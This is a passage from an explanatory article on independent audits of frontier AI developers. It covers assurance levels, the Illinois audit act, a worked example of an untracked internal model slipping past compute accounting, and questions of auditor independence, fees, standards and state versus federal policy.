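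| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | New evasion techniques | Several million dollars a year |

An auditor at the second level receives compute records but can't rule out an undisclosed run, because the records show only how the company says it divided its chips. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about compute largely on trust. Only their sample audit opinion for the third level (AAL-3) states that compute accounting has ruled out undisclosed runs above an agreed size.

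They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. They consider METR's review of an Anthropic risk report one of the first AAL-1 audits. They thought that if large investments began soon, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they stress how uncertain those dates are. The Illinois act gives auditors enough access to work at AAL-2, though an AAL-1 audit might well comply too. The act doesn't require the audit report to state a level.

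Brundage and colleagues also want each opinion to specify the conditions it rests on and to lapse when they change. A developer can change a model's filters, tools or instructions in an afternoon. Under the Illinois act, by contrast, a report stays on the company's website until the next one, even if the model has changed since.

Most of the arguments for the design come from other industries. Companies pay Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, to certify their products when buyers avoid uncertified ones, so audits can spread without a law. Aircraft certification became partly compulsory in 1926 with support from industry leaders who thought safety rules would help them sell flights. By contrast, approval before sale became mandatory for American drugs only after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Brundage and colleagues conclude from the two crashes of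 Boeing's 737 MAX that a regulator should not let a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

These comparisons support independent checks in general. They are weaker evidence that anyone can check AI well, because AI auditors lack the agreed tests that aircraft inspectors use, and AI systems change more often than aircraft.

### How an audit could pass without the compute

Suppose a developer has the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100 chips, as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and gives its Illinois auditor a list of five frontier models. The auditor confirms that the company published its framework, assessed all five models before releasing them, and sent the state its summaries on time. Senior staff oversee each procedure and know what it requires. The auditor reports that the company has substantially complied.

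A research team, meanwhile, has taken an older model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and put it through reinforcement learning that used another 2 × 10²⁵. Under the act's definition, the two stages add up:

(9 × 10²⁵) + (2 × 10²⁵) = 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations

This makes it a sixth frontier model. But the team recorded only its own stage, which was a fifth of the threshold, so nobody added the model to the list. Staff now use it every day to write code, with fewer restrictions than the public version. Nobody has lied to the auditor, and every document the auditor read was accurate. OpenAI had a similar problem in July 2026, when it overlooked one version of the research model it was shutting down.

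At 10% utilisation, the extra training would have occupied

(2 × 10²⁵) ÷ ((9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.10 × 7,776,000) ≈ 26,000 chips for 90 days,

or 1.5% of the fleet. Comparing the company's total declared work with its total capacity would not reveal the missing model, because the comparison could easily be off by 5%. The auditor would need a record of individual jobs that showed which model each one had started from.

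A careful auditor could still catch the problem through the required assessment of internal controls. The auditor might expose the weakness without measuring chips, by asking how the company compiles its list of models and who adds up the operations when one team builds on another's work. The report has to describe the information reviewed, so readers can check whether it mentions compute records. If it doesn't, the auditor probably took the list of models on trust.

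### Secrets, fees and missing standards

Developers have good reason to worry about giving outsiders access to their models, because any auditor could leak secrets. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. The Illinois act therefore lets a developer require auditors to work on its premises and take no notes or copies. That restriction is tolerable when an auditor is reading a safety policy, but compute accounting means comparing many thousands of job records, which would be hard without copying them into software. The company could provide a secure computer on site that runs the auditor's own tools. Job records can reveal research plans, but stealing them wouldn't give anyone a working model.

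The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois forbids either side from having a financial interest in the other, as well as fees that depend on the findings, but the auditor can still hope to be rehired the next year. In other fields, a common warning sign is a single client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. A specialist firm would find this hard to avoid because there are so few large AI developers. If it had six clients paying equal fees, each would provide about 17% of its income. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3, and they call for urgent research into other ways to pay for audits at the lower levels.

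The California Chamber of Commerce argued that registering auditors was premature because nobody had objective standards for judging their work. Its representative told legislators that a register without standards would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied that business depends on audited accounts and that registered auditors could build similar confidence in AI. The Chamber has a point, since Illinois law uses the phrase "generally accepted auditing standards", which comes from financial accounting, and Brundage and colleagues agree that no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI. An auditor can still establish whether a company followed its own framework, even without a perfect standard. The lack of standards matters more for judging whether the framework was good enough.

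There may also be too few people to carry out the audits. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer and still own shares in it. Brundage and colleagues would bar them from leading an audit of that company but let them do narrow technical tasks if they disclose their holdings. Illinois law allows this arrangement, since an accounting or law firm can qualify as an auditor if it has experience hiring the right specialists.

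The Illinois act seems to burden competition little, because its revenue threshold excludes start-ups. A $1 million audit would cost the smallest company covered 0.2% of its annual revenue. Complying with different rules in different states could cost more, and Levi and colleagues describe a growing patchwork of such rules. Voluntary audits put careful companies at a disadvantage, because they pay for audits that careless competitors skip.

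### Self-policing and the states

The Trump administration prefers to leave the matter to the companies. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves, which Basu (2026) lists among the accord's terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The case for this approach rests partly on the difficulty governments have in recruiting enough experts and keeping up with new models, which Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. They conclude that private auditors should do most of the auditing, but under public rules and with a public body that can punish negligent auditors. The accord includes private auditors but no such public body, although Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety.

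State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, argues in his office's announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, that California had to act because the federal government was "unable or unwilling" to.

Illinois lets a developer follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state act if the state has designated it as equivalent. To qualify, the federal measure must require incident reporting and independent audits at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois. The accord would be a poor candidate because its signatories can ignore it without penalty. Congress could also override the state laws with a weaker standard or with none, and could do so before Illinois requires its first audit in January 2028.
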